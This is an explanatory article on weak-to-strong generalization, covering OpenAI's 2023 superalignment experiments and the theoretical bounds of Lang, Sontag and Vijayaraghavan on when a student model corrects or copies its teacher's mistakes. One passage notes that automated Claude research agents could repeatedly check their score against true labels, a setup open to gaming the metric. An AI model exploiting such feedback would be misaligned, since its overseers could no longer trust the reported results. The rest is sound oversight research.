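# Vijayaraghavan's weak-to-strong theory and OpenAI's superalignment research agenda

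## What did OpenAI's superalignment team ask, and what did it find in 2023?

Weak-to-strong generalization is the effect in which a model trained on labels from a less capable source outperforms that source. Researchers at OpenAI named the effect in December 2023, in a study of whether people could one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In May 2024, Hunter Lang, David Sontag and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan published a mathematical theory of when the effect occurs, a question the OpenAI experiments had raised but not answered. An OpenAI grant partly funded their work.

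### The problem and the team

Developers train assistants such as ChatGPT largely with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses from a model and mark the better one. A reward model learns to predict those preferences, and developers then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure depends on people being able to tell good output from bad. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. Some of the reviewer's preferences would therefore be mistaken, and nobody would know which ones.

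Superalignment is OpenAI's name for the problem of aligning AI systems much more capable than the humans who supervise them. On July 5, 2023, the company announced a team to work on it, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical challenges within four years and promised 20% of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement. The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which could then do much of the remaining work. Training this system would require a training signal on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. One proposed source was scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. The team also wanted to understand generalization, meaning how a model trained on tasks people can check behaves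 on tasks they can't. The 2023 experiments were part of this work on generalization.

The team released its first paper on December 14, 2023. The accompanying post, OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), announced a $10 million grant programme. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, the company ran the programme with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for one-year fellowships worth $150,000. Applicants needed no previous experience in alignment. OpenAI listed weak-to-strong generalization first among the research directions it wanted to fund.

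The team lasted less than a year. On May 17, 2024, Fortune (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved it into broader research efforts after Sutskever and Leike left. A few days later, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it had never received anything close to the promised 20%. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that OpenAI reorganised its safety work again in July 2026, putting its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who both worked on the 2023 paper, carried on the weak-to-strong research at Anthropic.

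### The experiment

In 2023 nobody had a broadly superhuman model to supervise, so Burns and colleagues studied an analogy. A small language model (the teacher) stood in for the human supervisor, and a large one (the student) stood in for the superhuman system. The labels the teacher produces, called weak labels, may be wrong.

The student might do no better than its teacher, because training pushes it to reproduce the teacher's answers, including the mistakes. But a large model has already learned a great deal from its pretraining text. If it can write complicated code, it can plausibly also recognize, to some extent, whether code follows the user's instructions. The weak labels would then only need to indicate which task to perform, rather than teach the student how to perform it.

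The procedure for a given task has four steps:

1. Split the training data in half and fine-tune a small pretrained model on the true labels of the first half. This model is the teacher.
2. Run the teacher on the second half and keep its predictions as weak labels. On the language tasks these are probabilities, so they also carry the teacher's degree of confidence.
3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This model is the student.
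4. Fine-tune the same large model on true labels instead. Its performance is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task when nothing is wrong with the supervision.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, then PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher gets 0, and one that matches the ceiling gets 1. Computing PGR requires true labels, which the researchers had but a human supervising a superhuman system would lack.

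PGR can fall even as accuracy rises, because a stronger student can have a higher ceiling. In a side experiment on image classification, the teacher was AlexNet, an early image-recognition network with an accuracy of 56.6%. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of about 58%. A stronger student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, so weak supervision left more of its ability unused and its PGR was only 41.5%.

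For the main experiments, the team used base models from the GPT-4 family, which had been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. The computing power used to pretrain them spanned seven orders of magnitude. A "GPT-2-level" teacher is a small model from this family, not GPT-2 itself.

The tasks came from three settings. The first consisted of 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. The researchers turned them all into yes-or-no questions and balanced the answers so that guessing gives 50% accuracy. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model reads the moves of a game and predicts the best next move. The third was reward modelling, which used OpenAI's ChatGPT data. The model reads a conversation with two candidate responses and predicts which one a human labeller preferred. This setting is the closest of the three to how developers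 align assistants, although the team measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not train an assistant with it.

### Results of plain fine-tuning

Students outperformed their teachers in nearly every combination of task and model size. How far they did so varied a great deal.

| Setting | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student under the same teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets (median) | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
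| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% when teacher and student are close in size | PGR falls |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | No clear gain |

In the best-known result, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when it learned from a GPT-2-level teacher. Recovery was lower in the hardest case, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, where the median performance gap recovered (PGR) was about 25%. The language tasks may also have been easy ones for this purpose, because it took little to elicit what the models knew about them. On a sample of seven of these tasks, the largest models often did about as well with five solved examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on true labels.

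In the chess experiments, some large students with much weaker teachers solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without fine-tuning. PGR uses the teacher's performance as its baseline, so a student can score above zero even when weak supervision has made it worse at solving puzzles.

The results were weakest in reward modelling, which RLHF depends on. Burns and colleagues concluded from the results as a whole that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

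### Three attempts to recover more

The largest improvement came from a change to the training objective, which the paper calls an auxiliary confidence loss. Ordinary fine-tuning penalises the student for departing from the weak label. The new objective adds a penalty for departing from the student's own answer, rounded to a firm yes or no:

loss = (1 − λ) · CE(prediction, weak label) + λ · CE(prediction, student's own rounded answer)

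CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of the mismatch between a prediction and its target, and λ sets how much the student's own answer counts. Minimising the sum is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the two targets. Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, the student predicts "true", and λ is 0.75. The blended target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training favours "true" even though the teacher rated the statement probably false. The researchers raised λ from zero over the first fifth of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest, so the weak labels dominate at the start.

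This raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. OpenAI described GPT-4 trained this way with a GPT-2-level teacher as performing somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For small students the method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning, and it did not work on the ChatGPT preference data. To keep the student from drifting towards one answer for everything, the researchers set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes". This requires some knowledge of how often each answer is correct, and it is practical only when there are few possible answers.

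In chess, student models did well when their teachers were only slightly weaker, so the researchers tried bootstrapping. They put two models of intermediate size between the smallest and the largest. Each model learned from the labels of the one before it and then labelled a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles for the next. Accuracy kept rising with the size of the final student, whereas with plain fine-tuning it had levelled off. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. This makes sense, since a wide gap between teacher and student had not lowered PGR in those settings.

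For reward modelling, the team tried generative fine-tuning. Before the student saw any weak labels, they trained it on the text of the conversations and candidate responses, without the human preferences, aiming to make the subject matter more prominent in its internal representations. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even against a ceiling model given the same extra training. Stopping training at the best moment brought PGR to 30–40%, but finding that moment required the true labels, so this stopping rule isn't usable in practice and the higher figure only estimates what might be possible. Some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so training on them may have passed on a little of the ability that the weak labels were supposed to elicit.

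Many other methods helped little or not at all. Stronger regularization, which limits how closely fine-tuning can fit the labels, brought no significant improvement. Keeping only the labels the teacher was most confident in helped when the labels were very bad, around 60% correct, but stopped helping at around 70–80%. The team also had the student rephrase each input and penalised it for answering the two versions differently, but saw no gain on the language datasets it tried.

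These numbers date from 2023, and newer models have long surpassed those tested. Later work has also reached much higher PGRs on preference data. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a 4-billion-parameter student and a teacher an eighth of that size. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a chat-preference dataset and reached a PGR of 0.23. A group of Claude agents then searched for better methods for five days and reached 0.97. However, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, which is calculated from true labels. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) adds that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system brought no statistically significant improvement, so a high PGR on one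 pair of models is weak evidence about the next pair.

### Questions left to theory

Burns and colleagues acknowledged that it was not obvious why students should outperform their teachers. Plain fine-tuning rewards only agreement with the weak labels. Given unlimited data, a student that fitted those labels perfectly would reproduce the teacher, and PGR would be zero. The improvement must therefore come from something other than the training target, most likely what the student learned in pretraining. The researchers' working idea was that weak supervision succeeds when the right concept is already "salient" to the student. They had no good definition of salience and listed finding one as an open problem.

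Without an explanation of the effect, it is hard to know when to rely on it. The team could not explain why language tasks went so much better than reward modelling. It also had no way to estimate a student's error without true labels, which a human overseer of a superhuman system would not have.

The kind of mistake the teacher makes matters too. A teacher that mislabels a random 20% of examples gives the student no consistent wrong rule to learn, while an equally accurate teacher that always mislabels the same recognisable sort of example does give it one. The small models in the experiments made errors that depended on the example, and their students copied some of them. Burns and colleagues suspected that the outcome depends heavily on how a teacher's errors are structured and how easily a student can imitate them, but PGR represents each teacher only by its accuracy. They left open how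 much the errors matter and how different kinds of bias in the weak labels change what the student learns.

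## What did Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan prove?

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved upper limits on a student model's error that can be lower than its teacher model's error. Lang was Sontag's doctoral student at MIT, and Vijayaraghavan is a computer scientist at Northwestern University. They presented the paper at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine learning conference, and described their results as "a step toward a theoretical understanding" of what Burns and colleagues had observed. OpenAI funded them through a Superalignment Fast Grant, which 50 of 2,700 applicants received, according to *Research Highlight*, the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago's profile of another recipient there.

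The theory comes out of weak supervision, a branch of machine learning in which people train models on cheap, error-prone labels from simple rules or other models instead of paying human annotators. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan had published a paper in 2022 on choosing which weakly labelled examples to train on, and Lang later included the theory in a thesis, *Learning from Weak Supervision* (2025). Northwestern University's *Faculty Directory* lists Vijayaraghavan's field as theoretical computer science, particularly efficient algorithms for machine learning, data analysis and quantum information. He also had a background in the mathematics of graphs, and the weak-to-strong paper cites another of his 2024 papers, on splitting a graph into loosely connected parts, among its sources for the notion of robust expansion. The weak-to-strong paper's introduction is about cheaper training data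 and doesn't discuss AI risk.

### A teacher that looks for two words

The paper's running example is a teacher that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It labels a review positive if the word "incredible" appears and negative if "horrible" appears, and it abstains if neither does. (For simplicity, assume no review contains both.) The student is a classifier trained on these labels.

A negative review that calls the film horrible is covered, meaning that the teacher labels it, and the label is correct. One that contains the sentence "Watching it was an incredible burden" is also covered, but the teacher labels it positive. A negative review with neither "horrible" nor "incredible" is uncovered. The teacher error, α, is the share of covered reviews in a class that the teacher labels wrongly. Lang and colleagues treat each class separately because a rule can be accurate on negative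 reviews and inaccurate on positive ones.

The student trains only on the covered reviews but has to perform well on all reviews. It can beat the teacher on covered reviews by correctly labelling some that the teacher got wrong, which the paper calls pseudolabel correction. It can also do well on uncovered reviews, which is coverage expansion. In the main OpenAI experiments, the teachers labelled every training example, so those results are cases of pseudolabel correction.

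The teacher in this theory is a fixed function that always gives the same review the same label, so its mistakes depend only on the text. This description fits the teachers in the OpenAI experiments better than the random label noise that many earlier theories assume.

### Why earlier bounds fell short

Suppose the student is a model that only counts words. It can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and no weight on anything else. It then gets a perfect training score by agreeing with the teacher on every covered review, mistakes included, but it has no basis for classifying the rest. A student built on SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, does better with the same labels. A bound that takes no account of the student must hold for both, so it can't guarantee better results than the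 worse one achieves.

Fu and colleagues published a bound of this kind in 2020. If the teacher has the same error and the same coverage in both classes, the bound limits the student's overall error in the film-review example to:

P(covered) × 4α(1 − α) + P(uncovered)

If the teacher is wrong on 20% of covered reviews, 4α(1 − α) is 0.64, so the bound would allow a student that is wrong on 64% of them. The bound also counts every uncovered review as an error, although guessing would get about half of them right. A 2016 analysis by Ratner and colleagues assumed that the text of an example holds no information about the true label beyond what the weak label provides, which would make training a student pointless.

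The closest predecessor is a 2020 theorem by Wei and colleagues about self-training, in which a model learns from labels that a model produced. It also relies on expansion and allows a student to beat its teacher. But Wei and colleagues designed it for teachers that label every example. Applying it to a teacher that abstains requires counting each abstention as a mistake, and the theorem requires mistakes to make up less than a third of each class. The teacher must therefore cover more than two-thirds of the examples, but "incredible" and "horrible" cover only 6% of the film-review dataset.

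### Neighbourhood, robustness and expansion

The new bounds take account of the student through three definitions.

The neighbourhood of an example is the set of examples treated as close to it. For a film review, this could be its fluent paraphrases, or all the reviews within some distance of it in a model's internal representation. The theorems hold for any choice, as long as whenever one example is a neighbour of another, the reverse is also true. If a negative review that contains "an incredible burden" is wrongly labelled, changing the phrase to "a horrible burden" gives a correctly labelled neighbour and dropping the adjective gives an uncovered one, both of which are still negative.

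Robustness is the student's tendency to give an example and its neighbours the same label. In the strict sense, a student is robust at an example if it gives every neighbour the same label as the example. This is called adversarial robustness because an adversary could not change the student's answer by rewriting the review within its neighbourhood. A student can be perfectly robust without being accurate, for example by labelling every review positive.

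Expansion measures how widely sets of examples in one group have neighbours in another. Groups A and B satisfy (c, q)-expansion if, for every set that makes up more than a share q of B, its neighbours in A make up at least c times as large a share of A. The threshold q exempts small sets, which may have few neighbours by chance. Suppose B is the correctly labelled negative reviews, A is the wrongly labelled ones, c is 0.8 and q is below 0.5. Any half of the correctly labelled reviews must then have at least 40% of the wrongly labelled ones as neighbours. If c is 0, the wrongly labelled reviews may have no neighbours among the correctly labelled ones.

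For pseudolabel correction, the theorem requires this only of sets that a student of the chosen type could produce, since requiring it of every possible set would be very demanding. Each of these sets consists of the correctly labelled examples on which a given student is both right and robust. The value of c therefore depends on the type of student as well as on the data, and it is hard to measure.

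### The bound for pseudolabel correction

Lang and colleagues give a simplified bound in the main text, Theorem 4.1, and a tighter one in the appendix, Theorem B.1. Both concern the covered examples of one class. Let e be the weak error, the share of these examples on which the student disagrees with the teacher. For a fully robust student, Theorem B.1 is:

true error ≤ (e − α(2c′ − 1)) / (1 − 2c′α), where c′ = c / (1 − α + cα)

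It holds under three conditions:

- The teacher error α is above zero and below one half. Since c′ is at most 1, this also keeps the denominator positive.
- The correctly labelled examples expand to the wrongly labelled ones, with some c above zero.
- The student disagrees with the teacher, or fails to be robust, on at most a share 1 − q − α of the examples. This excludes students that are wrong about nearly the whole class and so have too few correct answers to pass on to neighbours.

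If the student is not robust on a share r of the examples, the numerator grows by 2c′αr.

The proof is short when the student is fully robust. Let a be the share of correctly labelled examples that the student gets wrong, and b the share of wrongly labelled examples that it gets right.

1. The student answers correctly on a share 1 − a of the correctly labelled examples. The condition on disagreement guarantees that this set is large enough to expand, so its neighbours include at least c(1 − a) of the wrongly labelled examples. A robust student gives these neighbours the same answer, and since they belong to the same class, the answer is correct for them too. Hence b ≥ c(1 − a).
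2. Wherever the student is right and the teacher wrong, they disagree. They also disagree wherever the student is wrong and the teacher right. Hence e ≥ (1 − α)a + αb.
3. The student's true error is (1 − α)a + α(1 − b), its new mistakes plus the ones it copied. Combining this with the previous inequality gives: true error ≤ e + α(1 − 2b).
4. The first inequality also implies that b is at least c′ × (1 − true error). Substituting this for b and solving for the true error gives the theorem.

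The third step shows why correction helps so much. If b is 0, the limit is e + α, which is the trivial bound. In the worst case, the student copies all the teacher's mistakes and makes a new one wherever it disagrees with the teacher. Each correction lowers the limit twice, because it removes a copied mistake and accounts for a disagreement that might otherwise have been a new mistake.

Suppose the teacher mislabels 20 of 100 covered negative reviews, so α is 0.2. Suppose also that c is 0.8 and the student disagrees with the teacher on 20 reviews, so e is also 0.2. Then c′ is 0.8 / 0.96, or about 0.83, and the bound is 0.067 / 0.667, or 10%, so the student makes at most half as many errors as its teacher. In the worst case the bound allows, 15 of the 20 disagreements are corrections and 5 are new mistakes, and the student copies the teacher's other 5 mistakes. If c is close to 0, the disagreements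 need not fall on the mislabelled reviews. The student could copy all 20 of the teacher's mistakes and add 20 new ones, so the guarantee weakens to 40%.

Theorem 4.1 is easier to read. For a fully robust student, it limits the true error to e + α(1 − 1.5c), which is the trivial bound minus 1.5cα to account for expansion. In the same example, the limit is 16%, still below the teacher's 20% error. The theorem also has stricter conditions on q and on how often the student may disagree with the teacher, though the example easily meets the disagreement condition, with 20% against a maximum of 32%.

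These bounds have advantages over the one by Wei and colleagues even when the teacher labels everything. The older theorem uses expansion in the opposite direction, from the student's mistakes on wrongly labelled examples to correctly labelled ones. It requires c to exceed α/(1 − α), which is 0.25 for a teacher with 20% error. Theorem B.1 works with any c above zero, although a very small c gives a weak guarantee. On the film reviews, measured expansion in one of the two classes fell below the older threshold. Wei and colleagues' main result also applies to a student trained on an objective that includes the amount of expansion, so that amount must be known before training. In the new bound, c affects only the guarantee.

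Both theorems describe error rates over the whole population of examples. Neither gives the number of training examples a student needs to reach a given weak error. Lang and colleagues leave this to standard results on learning from finite samples, which can be added without changing the rest of the argument.

### The bound for uncovered examples

Theorem 4.2 covers the reviews on which the teacher abstained. These reviews had no labels in the student's training, but they have neighbours among the reviews that the teacher labelled.

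Suppose the student gets an uncovered negative review wrong. If it is robust, it gives the same wrong answer to that review's neighbours. Where a neighbour has a correct label, the student disagrees with the teacher. Widespread mistakes on uncovered reviews would therefore cause widespread disagreement on covered ones, which a low weak error rules out. This argument needs expansion only from the uncovered examples to the correctly labelled ones. For a fully robust student, the error on uncovered examples is at most e / (c(1 − α)) or q, whichever is larger. With the same numbers as before, this limit is 31%.

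Theorem 4.2 gets a better limit by also assuming expansion from the uncovered examples to the wrongly labelled ones. The student's correct answers on uncovered reviews then carry over to neighbours that the teacher got wrong, which causes disagreement as well. Some of the observed disagreement is thus a result of the student being right, and less of it is left to be explained by mistakes. The limit for a fully robust student becomes:

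error on uncovered examples ≤ max(q, (e − cα) / (c(1 − 2α)))

In the example this is about 8%, provided q is no larger. The student must also fit the weak labels fairly well. Its weak error plus the share of uncovered examples where it isn't robust must be below c(1 − q − α).

Lang and colleagues explain in the conference version that the share of examples the teacher covers matters indirectly, although it does not appear in the formula. A teacher that labels more reviews gives each uncovered review more possible neighbours among the covered ones, which may increase c. But the extra labels may be less accurate, which would increase α.

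### Students that are robust on average

The theorems so far are useful only if the student is adversarially robust at most examples. This is a strong requirement, because a review may have thousands of paraphrases, and the student is not robust at that review if even one of them changes its answer. The students in the OpenAI study had no adversarial training and still outperformed their teachers.

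Lang and colleagues therefore relax the requirement in Theorem 4.3. They call a student η-robust at an example if it gives at most a share η of the example's neighbours, weighted by how common they are, a different label from the example itself. If the student labels an example and a random neighbour differently with probability γ, it fails to be η-robust on at most a share γ/η of the examples. For instance, if γ is 1% and η is 10%, the student is η-robust on at least 90% of examples, and in the running case the limit on the true error rises from 10% to at most 15%.

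In exchange, the data must satisfy a stronger condition. A student that may give different answers on some neighbours could do so on the very ones the argument depends on. For example, a set of correctly labelled reviews might have many close paraphrases in one small cluster of wrongly labelled reviews, and a few stray links to hundreds of others. Ordinary expansion counts all of these neighbours. But the student could answer differently across the stray links and still agree with the vast majority of neighbours, so its correct answers would reach only the small cluster.

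Robust expansion, the notion drawn from graph theory, rules this out. Examples are points in a graph, with links between neighbours, and each link's weight is the product of the two examples' probabilities. Robust expansion requires even the smallest group of neighbours that accounts for at least a share 1 − η of the total link weight to be large. Both theorems still hold when robust expansion replaces ordinary expansion and η-robustness replaces strict robustness.

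### Co-training as a special case

The bounds include a much older result. In 1998 Blum and Mitchell studied co-training, in which each example has two descriptions, or views, such as the text of a web page and the text of links to it. The teacher uses only one view and the student uses only the other. Blum and Mitchell assumed that the two views are statistically independent within each class, which makes the teacher's mistakes in that class unrelated to the student's view.

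To fit this into the new theory, Lang and colleagues count two examples as neighbours if they look identical to the student. The student necessarily gives them the same label, so it is perfectly robust. Independence means that any set of examples the student can pick out makes up the same share of the correctly labelled, wrongly labelled and uncovered groups, so c is 1 and q is 0. Both bounds then reduce to Blum and Mitchell's:

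true error ≤ (e − α) / (1 − 2α)

If the teacher error is 20%, a student that disagrees with the teacher on 26% of examples has a true error of at most 10%. A student that disagrees on exactly 20% makes no errors, because it disagrees on only the examples the teacher got wrong. In this setting, the bound by Wei and colleagues applies only to that perfect student, and no standard method is guaranteed to find it from a finite sample. Theorem B.1 also applies to imperfect students, and it gives a guarantee even when the views are partly dependent and c falls below 1.

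## Does the theory say that an overseer's errors are copied or corrected?

The theory allows either outcome. If a teacher's mistakes lie close to examples it labelled correctly, a student that gives similar examples the same answer must correct some of those mistakes. If the mistakes lie far from any correct label, or if the student's answer changes with the wording, the student may copy them all. Theorem B.1, the tighter of the two bounds on pseudolabel correction, quantifies these cases.

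### Three consequences of the bound

For a fully robust student, the true error is at most (e − α(2c′ − 1)) / (1 − 2c′α), where e is the weak error, α is the teacher error and c′ is a rescaled version of the expansion c. Three consequences follow from the theorem with a few lines of algebra, though Lang and colleagues do not state them.

The student must disagree with its teacher to some extent. An error rate can't be negative, so e must be at least α(2c′ − 1). In the earlier example, where the teacher mislabels 20 of 100 reviews and c is 0.8, this minimum is 13 reviews. The first step of the proof gives a stricter minimum of cα, or 16 reviews. A robust student that answers correctly wherever the teacher did will also disagree with the teacher, correctly, on at least a share c of the reviews the teacher got wrong. Any mistakes on reviews the teacher labelled correctly would add to the disagreements.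 The stricter minimum is above zero whenever c is, while α(2c′ − 1) is positive only if c′ exceeds one half.

The theory guarantees correction when the bound falls below α, which happens if e is less than 2c′α(1 − α), or about 27% in the example. A robust student that disagrees with its teacher on 16 to 26 of the 100 reviews therefore makes fewer mistakes than the teacher's 20, and at 16 it makes at most 4. Closer agreement with a flawed teacher gives a better guarantee because a robust student can't lower its disagreement by copying the teacher's mistakes, so the only disagreements it can remove are its own new mistakes. With weak expansion the guarantee is weak. If c is 0.1, the student must disagree on less than 4% of reviews for the guarantee to apply, and it may still make 18 mistakes.

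The third consequence is that, if c is above zero, a student can copy the teacher exactly only if it is non-robust on at least a share 1 − q of the correctly labelled examples, which is nearly all of them if q is small. An exact copy gets every mislabelled example wrong. But any set of correctly labelled examples larger than the share q that the expansion condition exempts has mislabelled neighbours, and a copy that was robust on the whole set would have to get those neighbours right. Being non-robust on so many examples is easier than it sounds, because under the strict definition a single paraphrase that changes the student's answer makes it non-robust on that review.

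If the guarantee fails, the student has not necessarily copied the teacher's mistakes. A student that disagrees with the teacher on 30 of the 100 reviews is above the threshold, and the bound allows it up to 25 mistakes. But it could have corrected all 20 of the teacher's mistakes and made only 10 new ones.

### Two students with the same weak labels

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb film reviews, with 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing, half of them positive. The teacher is the two-word rule from the running example, which covers 6% of the reviews. If both words appear, the more frequent one determines the label. Both students are linear classifiers trained on these labels, but one receives word counts and the other SentenceBERT's numerical representation of the text.

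| Accuracy on test reviews (%) | Teacher | Word-count student | SentenceBERT student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered, negative | 89.5 | 89.5 | 95.5 |
| Covered, positive | 67.1 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Uncovered, negative | – | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Uncovered, positive | – | 0.0 | 74.9 |
| All reviews | – | 50.1 | 81.8 |
| All reviews, after training on true labels | – | 84.9 | 89.4 |

The word-count student copied the teacher and labelled all the other reviews negative, which is no better than guessing. It could have done better, since it reached 84.9% when trained on true labels, but nothing stopped it from relying on the two words alone. Swapping "horrible" for "incredible" reverses its answer, so it is non-robust in the same way that an exact copy must be. The SentenceBERT student, trained on the same teacher labels, made less than half as many mistakes as the teacher on covered negative reviews.

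To measure expansion for the SentenceBERT student, the researchers needed neighbours of the mislabelled reviews. A language model first paraphrased each of these without either keyword, and GPT-4 then rewrote a sentence to include the keyword that gives the correct label. A classifier trained on true labels checked that the sentiment had not changed. The researchers trained the student five times on different subsets of the data and kept the lowest expansion they found. Putting their measurements into Theorem B.1 reproduces the bounds in the paper:

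| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher error, α | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Measured expansion, c | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Highest weak error in five runs, e | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Rescaled expansion, c′ (calculated) | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Weak error below which correction is guaranteed (calculated) | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Bound on true error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Highest true error in five runs, as reported | 0.04 | 0.35 |

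The bound guarantees correction for negative reviews but not for positive ones. Lang and colleagues conclude that the theory can distinguish the two cases, because the student's reported error was lower than the teacher's on negative reviews and higher on positive ones.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. The finding of no correction on positive reviews comes from the worst of the five runs. On average, the student was two percentage points more accurate than the teacher on these reviews, a difference of about ten test reviews, though the results varied by more than that between runs. The published figures for negative reviews are slightly inconsistent. The average error was 4.5%, so the worst run's error can't have been 4%, and it is unclear whether that run stayed below the 5% limit.

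The calculated bounds also leave out the term for non-robustness. For negative reviews, each 10% on which the student isn't robust would add 2.3 percentage points to the bound, and the guarantee would disappear at about 26%. The estimates of expansion, c, may be too low because only one neighbour was generated per review, or too high because only five students were tried. Lang and colleagues proved that expansion measured on enough data can't be much higher than the true value. However, that requires searching for the worst case, which is computationally infeasible, and they call their search a heuristic.

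### Copying in the OpenAI experiments

The students in OpenAI's experiments copied some of their teachers' mistakes and corrected others. Burns and colleagues measured agreement, the share of test examples on which student and teacher give the same answer (1 − e in the theory's notation). After plain fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, which is possible only if the student copied some mistakes. If a teacher is right on 80 of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 85, they share at least 5 wrong answers. But a student with high agreement can still be more accurate than its teacher. The robust student in the earlier example can agree with its teacher on 84 reviews, four more than the teacher gets right, and make only 4 mistakes.

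The student copied more of the teacher's errors as training went on. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on true labels often rose at first, then fell well before the end of its first pass through the training data. It had not yet seen any example twice, so it must have been learning patterns in the teacher's mistakes rather than memorising individual labels. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. Using the weak labels to decide when to stop gave only about a third of that improvement.

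Larger students copied fewer mistakes, even though they had more capacity to fit the weak labels. Theorem B.1 has no term for model size, but size could matter indirectly, because c depends on the type of student, and larger pretrained models may answer paraphrases more consistently. The theory is therefore consistent with the trend but doesn't predict it. OpenAI also found that penalising students for answering rephrased inputs differently brought no gain, which fits poorly with an explanation based on robustness. Perhaps the teachers made the same mistakes on the rephrased inputs as on the originals, in which case consistency would not have helped.

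Theorem B.1 and the remark by Burns and colleagues that unlimited data should lead to perfect imitation make different assumptions about the student, which is why they seem to contradict each other. The remark is about a student that can fit any labels. The theorem applies to students whose type or robustness prevents them from fitting the teacher's mistakes, and it requires a robust student to disagree with its teacher even over the whole population of examples. The plain fine-tuning objective does nothing to keep a flexible network robust. Lang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which students failed to match their teachers despite having the capacity, possibly because optimisation was difficult. They describe their assumptions as an attempt to capture whatever prevents exact copying.

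The amount of data can matter even when the student can represent its teacher exactly. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, analysed linear classifiers with far more features than training examples. Their teacher is barely better than guessing, and the student fits every weak label in its training set, including the wrong ones. As the problem grows, the student's accuracy on new examples approaches either 50% or 100%, and more weak labels can raise that limit from 50% to 100%. The theorem holds only up to a certain number of weak labels. Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate its teacher once the labels far outnumber the features, which would fit the remark by Burns and colleagues, but they did not prove this.

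### Mistakes that survive a paraphrase

The film-review teacher's mistakes are easy to undo because a paraphrase can replace the misleading word. But if a teacher labels every review of a sequel as positive, a paraphrase of a mislabelled negative review is still about a sequel, so all of that review's neighbours are mislabelled too. Expansion from the correctly labelled reviews is then close to zero. The theorem does not guarantee any correction in this case, and a student could copy the teacher's rule and still be perfectly robust.

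A wider neighbourhood does not easily solve this. c would rise if a review of a sequel and a review of an original film counted as neighbours when they made the same criticisms. But the student would then have to give both reviews the same answer, and a student that had learned the sequel rule would answer them differently.

Burns and colleagues tested how the structure of mistakes affects copying by comparing labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places. In one set of experiments, the teacher was a linear classifier that used some of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly, and the student gained little. When they instead flipped labels at random until they matched the teacher's accuracy, the student became far more accurate than its labels. They then added random flips to the labels of a 300-feature teacher. The student roughly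 matched that teacher's accuracy, so it removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. In a separate test on language tasks, they put all the wrong labels on the longest inputs. Students learned this pattern much faster than they learned a small model's mistakes.

In the most extreme test, every input included an added sentence giving the teacher's answer. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. The theory fits this result under either choice of neighbours. If paraphrases must keep the added sentence, mislabelled examples have no correctly labelled neighbours and c is zero. If paraphrases may change it, a student that relies on the sentence isn't robust. The confidence loss had achieved a PGR of about 0.8 on the original tasks. Here it averaged only 0.05, although it still helped on several tasks.

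However, the student does not necessarily copy a systematic mistake, because a c of zero removes only the guarantee. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies teachers that rely on misleading cues, such as the background in a photograph of a bird. In its linear model, the student's representation separates the cue from the object better than the teacher's does. If unusual combinations of cue and object are equally common in the teacher's and the student's training data, the student always improves on the teacher once it has enough weak labels. If their frequencies differ, the student may fail to improve even with unlimited weak labels.

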